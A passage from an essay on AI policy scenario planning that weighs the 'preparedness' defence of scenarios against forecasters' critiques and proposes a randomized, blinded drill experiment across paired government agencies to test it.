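Many scenario planners would say that this scoring overlooks the main purpose of scenarios, which is to prepare people, and that preparation can be useful even if events turn out differently. GO-Science says that readers need to suspend some disbelief to get value from its scenarios. RAND's report also puts preparation first, and argues from experience that planning for a hard scenario often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

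Forecasters can reply that somebody still has to choose the drills. The defence also includes the claim that people who have worked through one crisis will handle a different one better, which the experiments on scenario planning do not establish. The transport experts moved towards flexible plans, but nobody then tested them in a crisis. The players in the strategy game adapted, but to a kind of change that the designers had built in.

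A government could test whether scenario exercises help agencies handle events the scenarios did not cover. It could pair 20 agencies by size and function, then randomly choose one from each pair to spend two days on AI scenarios while the other spends two days on its usual emergency planning. Six months later, all 20 would face a surprise drill on an event that none of the scenarios covered, such as the sudden loss of an AI service that hospitals rely on. Judges who did not know which agencies had done the scenario work would record how long each agency took to reach a decision, whether it contacted the right people and what it overlooked.

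If scenario work made no difference, the agencies that had done it would have about a 1% chance of winning at least nine of the ten pairs. Such a result would strongly support the preparedness defence and justify using scenarios even when their capability floor is wrong. The government should also run a second drill that closely follows one of the scenarios. If the trained agencies did better only in that drill, the benefit would depend on having chosen the right scenario, and planners would need accurate forecasts.
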